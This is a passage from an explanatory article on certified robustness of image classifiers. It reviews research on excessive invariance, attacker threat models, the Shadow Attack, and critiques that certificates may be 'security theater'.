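A budget of 0.4 is very large, because 0.5 would let an adversary turn every image uniformly grey. Still, one published network had a proved accuracy of at least 87% at 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 images for this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched the human label 12% of the time, an advantage of 0.02 over guessing among ten digits.

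The proof of the 87% figure is still valid because it uses the corrupted-instance condition, under which the original label counts as correct. Under the error-region condition, keeping that label is a mistake whenever the digit itself has changed.

Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to explain how a classifier can be both accurate and too robust. Suppose the first feature of an input is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second feature is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in nearly all training and test data. A classifier that uses only the sign of the second feature is almost always right on the test set, even if an adversary can change every feature by 0.99. But the adversary can flip the true label by changing the first feature by more than 0.5, and the classifier's output stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is like the second feature,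 because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the images where the algorithm succeeded at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched the human labels 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

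There is less evidence for photographs. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a Euclidean change of 19, far more than the certified radii of up to 3.0 reported for smoothing. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 experiments in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual benchmark budget, misled human labellers. Current budgets for photographs are therefore probably too small for this problem to be common.

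A smaller budget does not remove the conflict, however. Random noise of length 19 leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise, so a good classifier should ignore that change but respond to the pineapple. No single Euclidean radius allows both. A metric that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

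### Attackers who make other changes

A certificate can also cover too few perturbations. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assume that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. It groups attackers by the inputs they can submit, in order to compare this assumption with actual security problems.

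| What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may notice any change to a given input | No convincing case found |
| The content of a given input must survive | A pirate crops or refilms a pay-per-view boxing match to evade a copyright filter |
| The input must look genuine | A banned visitor wears a disguise that also fools the guards |
| The input must carry some payload | A spammer composes an image containing an advertisement, or a programmer rewrites malware |
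| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Many papers use the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it but people do not. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a vandal could simply knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and that the car must handle missing signs anyway. A malware author can make any change that keeps the program working and has no reason to keep the change small in the detector's feature space.

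They also tested what was then the best MNIST defence, a network trained for a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left the digits readable to people. Drawing a random line across the image took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network.

Gilmer and colleagues describe another simple strategy, the test set attack, in which an attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier by increasing the error rate on unaltered inputs. Based on these error rates for CIFAR-10, an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average against the network that RobustBench ranks as most robust to perturbations bounded in the maximum norm, but 200 against the best ordinary network. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a higher test error should count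 as a loss of security unless the developers can justify it for a specific threat.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, takes a different view in the same paper, considering it more important whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. An attack that works on nearly every image may be more dangerous than occasional mistakes on ordinary images. He suggests weighting accuracy with and without an attack by how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, because its gain in accuracy under attack was about 13 times its loss in accuracy without an attack.

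### The case for small perturbations

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions optimised directly for the chosen metric and seemed not to carry over. Goodfellow still defended the work as basic research that might later help with security.

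*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes a stronger case for certification. The ℓₚ metrics include the Manhattan, Euclidean and maximum-norm distances. The paper treats robustness to perturbations bounded in these metrics as a minimal requirement for safe use of a model where security is critical. It also argues that certificates end the cycle in which new attacks keep breaking new defences.

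The first argument applies to attackers whose options include small changes. A pirate who can crop a video can also adjust its pixels slightly, so a filter that fails under slight adjustments can't stop the pirate. The argument is weaker when the attacker has no direct control over the input values, as with a physical road sign. Even where robustness to small changes is necessary, it is not sufficient, since a filter may resist every small adjustment and still miss a cropped video.

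A certificate ends the cycle of attacks and defenses only for one metric and one radius, so an attacker can switch to a rotation or another change that is large under that metric. Döttling and colleagues' theorem on metrics chosen after training assumes a known family of metrics, but nobody has a complete list of the changes an attacker might try.

### Certified labels and secure systems

Even with exact arithmetic and a suitable metric, a wrong label can receive a certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this with the Shadow Attack, which makes large but visually subtle changes to an image. The classifier then assigns the wrong label and certifies it with a large radius. The theorem still holds, as the paper acknowledges, because a valid certificate for the original image doesn't cover changes this large. But the attack misleads anyone who takes a large radius as a sign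 that the label is correct.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply model security and may amount to "security theater". A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest change of label. If an attacker has already altered the input, this may be the distance back to the correct label. The certificate does not distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones.

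They point out that even a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a vote share of 0.75 would receive a certificate at every input, with a radius of 0.34 at a noise level of 0.5.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a missing certificate may be the only reliable information a user gets from certification. This is reasonable for a single input of unknown origin, but certified accuracy on a test set also estimates a lower bound on accuracy for new inputs from the same source, provided every perturbation stays within the radius. This holds even if the operator cannot tell which inputs an attacker altered. Few real systems, however, can enforce a limit on the size of an attacker's perturbations.

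Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certified radii to skip regions where the label cannot change. It produced minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. These examples lie outside the certified regions, so they do not contradict the certificates. The researchers recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would help mainly against outsiders, since an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radii.

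Cullen and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but reply that calling the protection a guarantee may lead users to neglect other security measures. The second is that certification is still at the research stage and intended for technical users. They reply that these users also need to know its limits, and that less technical colleagues may overestimate what it provides. They have no data on how often users make this mistake, and they call for studies of how the wording of such guarantees affects expectations. The 2023 defence of ℓₚ certification predates their arguments and so does not answer them directly, but its claim of a minimal requirement is compatible with their main point, because meeting a minimal requirement does not make a system secure.

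They also want researchers to compare how much computation different certification methods need, test them on data closer to real uses, and explain what a given radius means for each data set. A radius of 2 around an image may contain images of several classes in one data set and no other images in another. They recommend that the software follow the example of OpenDP, an open differential privacy project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs. Researchers in that field had already found that rounding in the last digits could undermine a privacy guarantee, and they redesigned their noise samplers to prevent it.
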